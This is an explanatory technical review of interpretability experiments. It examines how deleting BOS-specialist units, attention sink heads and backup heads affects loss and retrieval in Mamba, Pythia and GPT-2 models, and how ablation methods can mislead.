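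Setting the output gate to one can amplify a channel rather than silence it. If a channel's output gate is usually around 0.05, the intervention raises it to 0.73 in Mamba-1 (the value of SiLU at one) and multiplies the output by about 15. A model that guessed evenly among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats, so a rise of 20 or more means the model has become confidently wrong. This probably happens because thousands of channels that are normally almost shut add much larger outputs to the residual stream. Jiang instead treats the intervention as a stronger version of silencing, and the result as confirmation that the effect runs through Mamba's selective gating.

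Mamba-2 is damaged far less by this intervention, perhaps because it normalises the units' outputs after the output gate, which limits their combined size. This normalisation also makes the silencing results harder to interpret. If the silenced heads held half of the energy in a normalised group, the remaining outputs would grow by 41%, and that growth would cause some of the damage. The random sets control for this only if their outputs are about as large as the specialists', but Jiang and Zhang matched the sets by number rather than by output size.

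The damage depends on which layers are silenced. In the smallest Mamba-1, silencing specialists in the first layer alone produces 46% of the effect of silencing them everywhere, compared with 13% in the largest. Silencing those in the middle third of the layers raises the loss by only about 0.05 nats in either model. The specialists' function may be distributed over more layers in the larger model, or its layers may compensate for one another, in which case deleting units in one part of the network would understate what that part does.

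Seven of the eight main results for Mamba-2 remain clearly above zero when the texts are 2,048 tokens long instead of 512. The exception is the smaller Mamba-2 on Pile-10k with its output gates set to one, where the effect falls from 0.62 to 0.12 nats.

The newline results depend much more on the text. In the largest Mamba-2, silencing the specialists worsens the newline score by 7.42 nats on WikiText-2 but by only 1.57 on Pile-10k. Wikipedia articles use newlines regularly, whereas the Pile also contains code, lists and poetry, and Jiang suggests that the model has tied its handling of BOS to the Wikipedia pattern. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the result also depends on the threshold that defines a specialist. On WikiText-2, the newline effect is +3.11 nats at the standard threshold of 0.5 but −1.70 at 0.4, where silencing the specialists does less harm than silencing random heads.

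### The gate and the output

A head is classed as a BOS-specialist by its timestep, but the results so far come from changing its output. A head could have an unusual timestep at BOS and be important for some other reason.

Jiang and Zhang found that disturbing the specialist heads' timesteps in Mamba-2 changes the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the heads' outputs changes it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The model relies on what these heads produce, but the rise in their gates at BOS has little effect on the loss for the scored tokens.

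This follows from how the zero intervention works in Mamba-2. Before softplus, the raw number for a head is the sum of a part that depends on the token, $p_t$, and a learned constant $b$. The intervention removes only the first part:

$$\Delta_t = \ln(1+e^{p_t+b}) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \Delta = \ln(1+e^{b})$$

Suppose $b$ is −3 and $p_t$ is 3 at BOS and 0 elsewhere. The timestep is normally 0.69 at BOS and 0.05 at other tokens, and the intervention makes it 0.05 everywhere. The head no longer singles out BOS, but it still writes to its state, forgets at a steady rate and produces an output.

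In Mamba-1, the intervention of the same name sets the final timestep $\Delta_t$ to zero, so the update $h_t = e^{\Delta_t A} h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t$ becomes $h_t = h_{t-1}$. Since the state starts at zero, it stays there, and the channel never stores anything. It can still pass on its current input through a direct connection. A large effect in Mamba-1 would therefore show that the model needs the channel's memory, but would give little evidence about whether it needs the large gate at BOS. Comparing the two architectures on this intervention would be misleading.

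In Mamba-2, then, the state sink helps identify important heads more than it explains why they are important. A constant can replace the token-dependent gate with little harm to the model, but the head's output can't be replaced with zero. Jiang calls the state sink "an active anchor, not a null no-op". The heads are active, but the small timestep effect doesn't support the idea that a strong write at BOS anchors the model.

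Replacing each specialist head's output with its average over other texts, as suggested earlier for the Pythia heads, would show whether that output has to depend on the text. The grid's average intervention doesn't test this, because it fixes the output gate but lets the quantity the gate multiplies vary.

### Finding a fact in a long text

The most dramatic result comes from one of the RULER tests, which hides a fact in filler text and asks for it at the end. Jiang and Zhang placed the fact 15%, 50% or 85% of the way through and ran 30 trials in each condition. The table shows the share of successes, with the loss per answer token in brackets. The last row for each model shows the effect of deleting the non-specialists with the largest raw gate values, again matching the number of specialists in each layer.

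| Model | Units deleted | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 2.8B | None | 1.00 (0.10) | 0.93 (0.48) |
| Mamba-1 2.8B | BOS-specialists | 0.00 (8.67) | 0.03 (8.29) |
| Mamba-1 2.8B | Random others | 1.00 (0.18) | 0.93 (0.43) |
| Mamba-1 2.8B | Others with large raw gate values | 0.00 (9.44) | 0.00 (10.06) |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | None | 1.00 (0.03) | 1.00 (0.05) |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | BOS-specialists | 0.00 (9.70) | 0.00 (9.51) |
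| Mamba-2 2.7B | Random others | 1.00 (0.02) | 1.00 (0.30) |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | Others with large raw gate values | 1.00 (0.54) | 0.97 (0.76) |

At 1,024 tokens, deleting the specialists reduces both models from 30 successes out of 30 to none. In Mamba-2, deleting the same number of other heads does almost no harm, even when those heads have large raw gate values. This is good evidence that something about the specialists matters for this task.

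In Mamba-1 the evidence for specificity is much weaker. Deleting the non-specialists with large raw gate values also abolishes retrieval, with a slightly higher loss than deleting the specialists. Removing a random 29% of the channels doesn't abolish it, so the number of channels removed can't explain the effect by itself, but neither can their being BOS-specialists. Jiang's explanation is that several different sets of channels matter for retrieval in this model.

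How Jiang and Zhang chose this second control may help explain the difference. They ranked units by the average absolute value of the raw number, so a strongly negative value counts as large. But a raw value of −6 gives a timestep of only 0.002, which belongs to a channel that forgets very slowly. If many of the selected Mamba-1 channels were of this kind, the control removed the model's long-term memory, and the model would be expected to fail a retrieval test. Ranking by the timestep would avoid this problem.

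The retrieval test used only one random set per model, while the main Mamba-2 results used 30. Another draw might have included some critical units. Running more draws would take little compute and would show how often a random deletion breaks retrieval.

It is also unclear how much of the failure concerns retrieval. The damaged model's loss of 9.70 nats per answer token is close to the 10.8 nats of uniform guessing. The model may have lost the stored fact, or it may have become bad at predicting anything that far into a text. The loss on ordinary words near the end of the same prompts would help distinguish the two, because a failure specific to retrieval would leave predictions of those words largely intact.

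### The same test in transformers

Jiang and Zhang call attention sink heads replaceable, but their experiments on Pythia models allow a more direct comparison with Mamba. They zeroed every sink head in every layer and scored the first eight tokens after BOS, as in the Mamba experiments. The table shows how much more loss this added than zeroing 30 random sets of other heads.

| Model | WikiText-2 | Pile-10k |
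|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Pythia 410M | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2.22 | 1.92 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.58 | 1.66 |

Deleting the heads in Pythia 2.8B and the channels in Mamba-1 2.8B has almost the same effect on Pile-10k (1.66 and 1.64, respectively). On WikiText-2, the effect is about a third larger in Mamba-1. Pythia 1.4B comes closest to Mamba-1 2.8B on that dataset, but it is a weaker comparison because it is half the size. Mamba and Pythia were trained on the same collection of text, which makes comparing them fairer than most such comparisons. If effects of this size mean the Mamba channels are necessary, the Pythia heads are necessary too.

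The Pythia controls also have a weakness. In these experiments, a head counts as a sink head if it gives BOS more than 0.10 of its attention on average, a much looser threshold than the 0.3 used by Gu and colleagues. Between 15% and 97% of heads in the middle and late layers qualify. A layer where 97% of heads are sink heads doesn't have enough other heads for a control set of equal size, so the control must have been smaller there or included heads from other layers. Deleting the random sets in Pythia 1.4B increased loss on WikiText-2 by only 0.13 nats. Some of the gap between deleting sink heads and deleting control heads could reflect where the control heads were, and not just whether they were sinks.

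These results differ from those of the pruning studies, which found many sink heads removable, partly because of the number of heads removed. Jiang and Zhang removed all the sink heads at once, while Sok and colleagues removed either one head or up to a quarter of them. Removing a quarter of Llama's heads still raised its loss by about one nat, so the two sets of results conflict less than they first appear to.

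The choice of which tokens to score matters at least as much. If a deletion raised the loss by 2.22 nats per token on the first eight tokens of a 512-token text and had no effect afterwards, the average increase would be only 0.03 nats per token. A multiple-choice exam scores the answer at the end of a question, where the model has plenty of earlier text to use. A head could therefore help a lot with the opening words of a document but hardly affect the exam score.

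The models also differ, and the eviction experiments showed how much the choice of model can matter. No one has run both tests on the same model, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the scoring.

Jiang and Zhang ran the retrieval test only on Mamba, so the result can't be compared with Pythia. It may still reflect a real difference between the architectures. The models they tested are also several years behind current ones and included no hybrids, whose attention layers could retrieve a fact even if the recurrent layers had lost it.

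### Other interventions on early tokens

Two studies from 2025 intervened on the first part of a text in Mamba without selecting units by their gates at BOS. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) rewrote recurrent layers as token-to-token weights, set the weight from one chosen token to the last token to zero in nine consecutive layers, and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. The prompts were 672 incomplete factual sentences, such as one about who owns Beats Music, that every model in the main comparison could complete correctly.

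Blocking the first token had little effect in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. It clearly lowered the probability of the right answer in GPT-2 and in nearly all the Llama 3 and Mistral models tested, mostly in the final layers. Blocking the subject of the sentence did substantial harm in every model, so the method can detect a dependence in Mamba.

This result need not conflict with the damage from deleting BOS-specialists, because the two interventions remove different things. Endy and colleagues cut only the direct link from the first token to the last, within a limited range of layers. The first token could still influence the answer through the tokens in between, and the units still carried everything else. Their result fits the split between gate and output in Mamba-2. The specialist heads may be important for what they carry about the rest of the text, and their trace of BOS may contribute little.

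*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* reports that the first token's weight grows with depth in Falcon-Mamba-7B. Endy and colleagues tested the same model and found no pronounced dependence on the first token in any of their recurrent models. A large weight on the first token, as in a state sink, therefore need not mean that an answer relies on that token, at least for short factual prompts.

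The other study found that Mamba does rely on some units to remember the start of a list. Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, gave Falcon-Mamba-7B lists of 8 to 128 short statements, such as "Mike likes Sara", and then asked about one of them. Recall was best for statements near the beginning and the end. To find the channels responsible for recalling the early statements, they multiplied each channel's decay factors over the whole list. A channel counted as long-term memory if more than 70% of the numbers in its state would keep at least 70% of their original size. Over 500 tokens, this requires an average decay factor of about 0.9993 per token.

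They then set the decay factors of these channels to zero at the first statement, in the three layers with the most such channels. Recall of the first statement fell sharply, but it stayed largely intact when they did the same to an equal number of random channels.

The update rule suggests that a decay factor of zero erases what the state already holds but still lets the current token write to it. The intervention would therefore erase the earlier words of the statement and any token before it, including BOS if there was one. Airlangga and colleagues instead describe it as stopping early information from entering the channels. Part of the damage could come from losing BOS, and erasing the state just before the first statement begins would test for that.

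When the team filled the starting state of layer 31 with random numbers between zero and one instead of zeros, recall improved mainly for statements in the middle of the list. The team suggests that starting from zero gives early items an advantage. If so, some of the first token's influence in Mamba comes from being written into an empty state, and would remain even if no gate opened unusually wide for it.

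Channels that forget slowly also matter for factual sentences. Endy and colleagues divided channels into thirds by their learned decay and blocked the flow of information from the subject to the last token in one third at a time. Blocking the slowest-decaying third did about as much harm as blocking all channels, while blocking the fastest did almost none.

These slow channels are probably distinct from the BOS-specialists, since the specialists overlap little with the units whose states last longest. Retrieval in Mamba-1 may well need both kinds of channel, which would explain why deleting either set alone destroyed it.

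## Comparing sets of units: can others do the same job?

Jiang and Zhang found two sets of Mamba-2 heads that barely overlap, and deleting either set does similar damage. Similar damage doesn't prove that the sets are interchangeable, but testing combinations of deletions can show how they are related.

### What single and joint deletions show

Suppose a model's loss rises by 5 nats without a constant bias of at least 1, and units A and B each supply a bias of 1. Deleting either unit alone leaves the loss unchanged because the other still supplies enough bias. Deleting both raises the loss by 5 nats. A and B are interchangeable, but single deletions can't show this, because the loss would also stay the same if both units were idle and either one were deleted.

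The table compares this case with four others. Each job that fails adds 5 nats to the loss. A and B can be single units or sets, and a set's remainder is what is left after removing any units that A and B share.

| Relation between A and B | Delete A | Delete B | Delete both | Delete A's remainder | Delete B's remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough for the job | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
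| Both are idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| They do separate jobs | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| They do successive steps of one job | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| They share one vital unit | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is the only one in which deleting both units does more damage than the sum of the single deletions. Some researchers use "redundancy" for the opposite result. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, counts a joint effect below the sum as redundancy and one above it as coupling. The two conventions probably differ because one starts from a model without the units and the other from the complete model. If a model has neither A nor B, and adding either one gains 5 nats, adding both may also gain only 5, which is less than the sum. For the same pair in the complete model, deleting either one loses nothing and deleting both loses 5 nats, which is more than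 the sum.

Heads that are called redundant may not be able to replace each other. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the term for two heads in a transformer that classifies particle jets. Deleting both heads lowers the model's score by 0.73, but the drops from deleting each one alone add up to 2.24. Deleting at least one of them alone must therefore lower the score by 1.12 or more, and deleting the other as well recovers some of that loss. This pattern fits two heads that partly offset each other better than two heads that can replace each other.

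Deleting two heads together can raise prediction loss by more than the sum of their separate effects even if neither is a backup for the other, because loss is not a linear function of the heads' contributions. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens and the right one leads by 4 logits. Two heads contribute 2 logits each to that lead, and neither affects the other. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-4})$, or 0.02 nats. Deleting either head raises it by 0.11 nats, but deleting both raises it by about 0.67, three times the sum of the separate increases. Measuring the damage in logits avoids this problem.

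### Two sets of heads in Mamba-2

One of Jiang and Zhang's sets contains the BOS-specialists, heads whose gates open more at BOS than elsewhere. The other contains the same number of heads, chosen for their high activation. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, each set has 254 heads, and the two share 13, about as many as two random sets of that size would share. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, each set has 251 heads, and the two share 11, fewer than the roughly 20 expected by chance.

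Jiang and Zhang then separately silenced the heads shared by both sets and the heads left over in each. The table shows how much more this raised the loss on WikiText-2, in nats, than silencing random sets of the same size. The specialists' figures differ from those in the main experiments because the controls are different.

| Heads silenced | 1.3B, after BOS | 1.3B, newline | 2.7B, after BOS | 2.7B, newline |
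|---|---|---|---|---|
| All specialists | 0.81 | 1.76 | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| All high-activation heads | 3.22 | 8.24 | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| Shared heads only | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 3.40 |
| Specialists, without the shared heads | −1.11 | −1.29 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| High-activation heads, without the shared heads | 2.01 | 3.53 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

In the smaller model, silencing the high-activation heads does four to five times as much damage as silencing the BOS-specialists. The 11 heads in both sets can account for most or all of the specialists' effect, and silencing the other 240 specialists does less damage than silencing random heads. Whether a head is a BOS-specialist is therefore a poor guide to its importance in this model.

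In the larger model, the pattern after BOS is reversed. The unshared specialists have a larger effect than the control, but the unshared high-activation heads don't. The 13 shared heads raise the loss by about 0.1 nats each, while the other 241 high-activation heads raise it by only 0.32 nats in total, or about 0.001 each.

The larger model's newline score is the only score on which deleting both remainders, one at a time, does more damage than deleting random heads. This is the best evidence about interchangeability, because deleting one remainder leaves the other set complete. Deleting the unshared specialists does 6.58 nats more damage than the control, and deleting the unshared high-activation heads does 1.68 nats more. Each set thus contains heads whose work the other set can't fully take over. However, the newline results depend more than the others on the choice of text, and Jiang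 and Zhang report this comparison only for WikiText-2.

The remaining heads could include backups even if silencing them alone does no special harm. In the larger model after BOS, silencing the 241 unshared high-activation heads raises the loss no more than silencing random heads. But silencing them along with the 13 shared heads raises it by 2.40 nats, compared with 1.26 for the 13 alone. The 241 heads seem to matter more once the 13 are gone, as backups would. However, the curvature of the loss could produce the same pattern, and these figures are relative to different controls.

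In Jiang and Zhang's experiments, deleting either set does damage even though most of the other set is still running, so neither is enough by itself. They do not report deleting both full sets together, which would show whether the sets partly compensate for each other.

### A circuit, or part of one

In interpretability research, a circuit is a set of units that together carry out a computation. Jiang and Zhang conclude that their method for finding heads "recovers a circuit, not the circuit". The second half of this claim has good support. A different selection method finds other heads that matter, so the specialists can't be the whole mechanism.

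The first half needs a test that they did not run. Deleting a set can show that a model needs it, but not that the set can do the job. Showing that requires keeping the set and switching off everything else. Gong and colleagues used a version of this test on GPT-2 small, replacing the output of every head outside a proposed circuit with that head's average. They then checked whether deleting the name movers, which help produce the right name, had the same effect on the circuit as on the full model. The two effects differed by 0.47 for a circuit without backup heads, and by 0.24 after they added eight heads their method picked out.

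Without such a test on Mamba-2, we can't rule out that the specialists and the high-activation heads are parts of one larger circuit. Jiang and Zhang suggest something similar when they describe the state sink as spread over overlapping sets of heads. This reading also fits the deletion results better than two alternative circuits would. They recommend that researchers who locate a mechanism with one method try a second method and delete both remainders, which took them only two more runs. A third run that deletes both full sets together would also be useful.

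They also say that this problem doesn't arise in the Pythia transformers. Their evidence is that few Pythia heads respond to exactly two classes of token, and that deleting those heads changes the loss by at most 0.16 nats. However, they do not report a second set of Pythia sink heads chosen in a different way, so they do not make the comparison that exposed the problem in Mamba-2.

### Heads that respond alike

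The dual heads, whose gates respond to exactly two of the four token classes, might also be able to do the specialists' job. Jiang and Zhang averaged each head's raw gate value at BOS and at newlines, then compared the two patterns across a set of heads. The cosine similarity between the patterns is about 0.9 for dual heads and 0.53–0.54 for the specialists.

Little of this similarity is specific to the dual heads. Random sets matched for size and depth reach 0.82–0.86, and heads that respond to three or more classes reach 0.90–0.91. Most heads that react to boundaries seem to react similarly to BOS and newlines.

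Deleting heads separates the dual heads from the specialists more clearly. On WikiText-2, deleting the larger model's dual heads raises loss on the tokens after BOS by 1.14 nats more than deleting random heads does, but its effect on newline loss is 5.79 nats lower. For the specialists, both differences are positive, at 1.84 and 7.42 nats. The dual heads' newline difference is negative because deleting random sets of 1,810 heads raises newline loss by about 4.9 nats, whereas deleting the dual heads lowers it by 0.87. On Pile-10k this difference is +0.53 nats, so the negative result doesn't carry over to other text.

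Retrieval also depends less on the dual heads than on the specialists, although there are seven times as many dual heads. Without the dual heads, the larger model still finds the hidden fact in 40% of trials at 1,024 tokens and 27% at 2,048, but it never finds the fact without the specialists.

The number of heads matters even more when the intervention sets their output gates to one. On WikiText-2, this raises the loss after BOS by 17.07 nats for the dual heads and 2.66 for the specialists, a ratio of 6.4. The dual set is 7.1 times as large, so its effect per head is slightly smaller. Jiang and Zhang therefore attribute its larger total effect to its size.

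They also silenced both groups at once in the larger model. The figures below are increases in loss, in nats, without subtracting a control.

| Heads silenced | Newline | After BOS |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 7.50 | 2.06 |
| Dual heads | −0.87 | 2.75 |
| Both | 9.36 | 4.16 |
| Sum of the separate effects | 6.63 | 4.81 |

Removing both the specialists and the dual heads raises the newline loss by 9.36 nats, more than the 6.63 obtained by adding the effects of removing each group alone. Jiang and Zhang take this excess as a sign that the two groups are not redundant, but partial backup would produce such an excess. Removing the dual heads lowers the loss by 0.87 nats when the specialists are running, but raises it by 1.86 when the specialists have already been removed. The dual heads may therefore take over some of the specialists' work, but only a small part, because removing the specialists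 raises the loss by 7.50 nats even when every dual head is available.

This evidence for backup is weak. The joint deletion removes 40% of the model's heads, and no control removes that many at random, so the extra damage could come from the model breaking down generally. On tokens after BOS, the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects, which gives no sign of backup.

### How models repair themselves

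Other heads compensate for deleted ones in some transformers. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model during factual recall, a later layer often made up for part of the loss. This was surprising because the models had been trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might teach a network to develop backups.

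In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) separated two kinds of repair in GPT-2 small. When they disabled the three name movers, backup heads attended more to the right name and copied it to the output. Other heads normally lower the probability of a name that the model is already about to predict. With the name movers gone, these heads had less to suppress, so they lowered the name's probability less. The output recovers in both cases, but only the backup heads do the same job as the missing ones.

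Repair is also common outside this task. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct contribution to the prediction was largest. For many heads in later layers, the model partly repaired the loss. For example, disabling a head that contributed 1 logit might lower the output by only 0.6. The amount of repair varied from token to token.

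Gong and colleagues deleted the name movers in GPT-2 small and froze the backup heads at the outputs they would have had in the intact model, to show that the backup heads cause the repair. Freezing them lowered the margin between the right and wrong names by 0.57 logits beyond the effect of the deletion alone. Freezing the eight heads that their own method ranked highest lowered it by 0.90, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation.

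The backups also seem to be specific to the name movers. Gong and colleagues deleted 16 other groups of three heads, chosen to do about as much damage at a similar depth, and found that the new rankings of the remaining heads no longer picked out the known backups. The method works much better on this well-known example than in general. In twelve other cases covering several mechanisms, its scores agreed with the measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

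Similarly, deleting heads one at a time can miss their importance. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Roccotelli and colleagues (2026) tested all 45 pairs among ten GPT-2 heads involved in the same name task. Three of the heads had almost no effect when deleted alone, but contributed substantially in combination with others.

### Repair weakens in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much of a loss each kind of repair restores. They deleted heads that retrieve the right name and compared what those heads had contributed with how far the output actually fell:

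$$H = D - R - B - N$$

Here $D$ is the deleted heads' direct contribution and $H$ is the drop in the model's margin, both in logits. $R$ is the part restored by weaker suppression, $B$ is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and feed-forward layers, and $N$ is a correction for the final normalisation. After the top ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL were deleted, repair restored 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, the other heads and feed-forward layers for 0.51, and normalisation for most of the rest.

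Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models after removing a contribution of 0.5 logits from each. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, recovered all of it and ended with a margin 0.05 logits higher than before. The largest, with 12 billion, still had a loss of 0.38 logits. One reason is that the small model's suppressing heads normally subtract 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the large model, so they can offset more of the loss by suppressing less.

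The larger models still have backup heads. Holding the selected backups at their normal outputs in the 12-billion-parameter model increased the damage by 0.30 logits. Covering most of the positive response took 34 heads in that model, but only one in the 1-billion-parameter model. However, the net restoration is small, perhaps because other heads change in the opposite direction.

These results suggest that even if deleting heads from a small transformer does no harm, those heads may have been active, and the same deletion might do more harm in a larger model of the same family. But the results come from one kind of sentence and concern heads that retrieve names. Gupta and colleagues exclude attention to BOS when choosing these heads.

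Sink heads don't obviously follow the trend toward weaker repair in larger models. Jiang and Zhang found that deleting them did somewhat less damage in Pythia 2.8B than in Pythia 1.4B, whereas weaker repair would suggest more. However, they did not match the contributions they removed.

### Can one sink head take over from another?

No published experiment seems to test directly whether other units can do the same job. Sok and colleagues describe many sink heads as redundant because pruning them reduces performance only slightly. This shows that the heads can be removed, but not that any other head does more work after they are gone.

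The closest result concerns tokens in image models. In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a vision transformer in which two or three image patches usually become strong sinks. When they masked the strongest one from the tenth layer onwards, another patch became a sink within a few layers. Masking that patch produced a further substitute, and the substitutes appeared in a roughly fixed order. The model can therefore replace its sink tokens, but all its heads were still running, so their attention moved to a different patch and no head replaced another.

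Language models may have something similar. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that additional sink tokens appear at the depth where the sink on BOS is weakest, and last for 2 to 22 layers. This is consistent with these tokens taking over from the BOS sink, but the finding comes from observing intact models. Testing it would require weakening the BOS sink and checking whether more of these tokens appear.

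The freezing test could settle whether sink heads compensate for one another. Researchers would delete half of a model's sink heads and measure the loss, then repeat the deletion while holding the other half at their normal outputs. If the loss were higher the second time, the surviving sink heads must have been compensating. The test would have to include text on which the deleted heads are active.

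### How deletion can mislead

All of these comparisons assume that the experimenter deleted the right thing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, checked existing code for deleting heads and found that it did not delete single heads at all. In GPT-2, each layer joins the outputs of its heads end to end and multiplies them by a matrix $W_O$:

$$u = \big[\,o^{(1)}, o^{(2)}, \dots, o^{(12)}\,\big]\, W_O$$

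Deleting a head requires zeroing its section of the bracket. The faulty code instead zeroed a section of $u$, after the matrix had mixed the heads together. For example, if two heads output the numbers $a$ and $b$, the matrix might produce $(a+b,\; a-b)$. Deleting the first head should leave $(b,\,-b)$, but zeroing the first number of the result leaves $(0,\; a-b)$, which still depends on both heads.

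Huang ran both versions on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and measured how much the log-probability of the right word dropped when the model completed a repeated sequence of four words. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.057, and their top five heads by importance did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001. Sok and colleagues avoid this error because they zero part of the output matrix itself.

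Some measures can hide an effect even when the deletion is done correctly. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the word sequences right and none of a set of addition problems. Its accuracy on the additions couldn't fall, and its accuracy on the sequences, like a multiple-choice score, could stay the same even if the model became less confident. Log-probability still changed on both tasks.

Controls also need to match the tested heads by layer, not just in number. Four of Huang's five most important heads were in the first two layers, whereas a random set drawn from the whole model would mostly contain heads from later layers. Huang therefore also compared the five with random heads from the same layers. On sequences not used to choose the heads, deleting one of the five increased the loss by 0.41 nats on average, compared with 0.05 for the layer-matched controls.

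That result shows that the five heads matter, but not that they are specialised for repeating words. Huang tested whether deleting them hurt the repetition task more than the addition task, compared with deleting random heads. The evidence was suggestive in the first run ($p = 0.078$) and weaker in a larger run ($p = 0.274$). The same doubt applies to the retrieval failures in Mamba.

Zeroing can also push a model into internal states that never occurred in training. In a review of the method, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) cite a finding that activations in deep models can shift to four or five times their normal size after a deletion. Replacing a unit's output with its average reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the average can also be unusual for a particular text. Kadem and Zheng add that some backup heads become active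 only after a deletion, so the redundancy seen in an experiment may play no part in how the intact model works.
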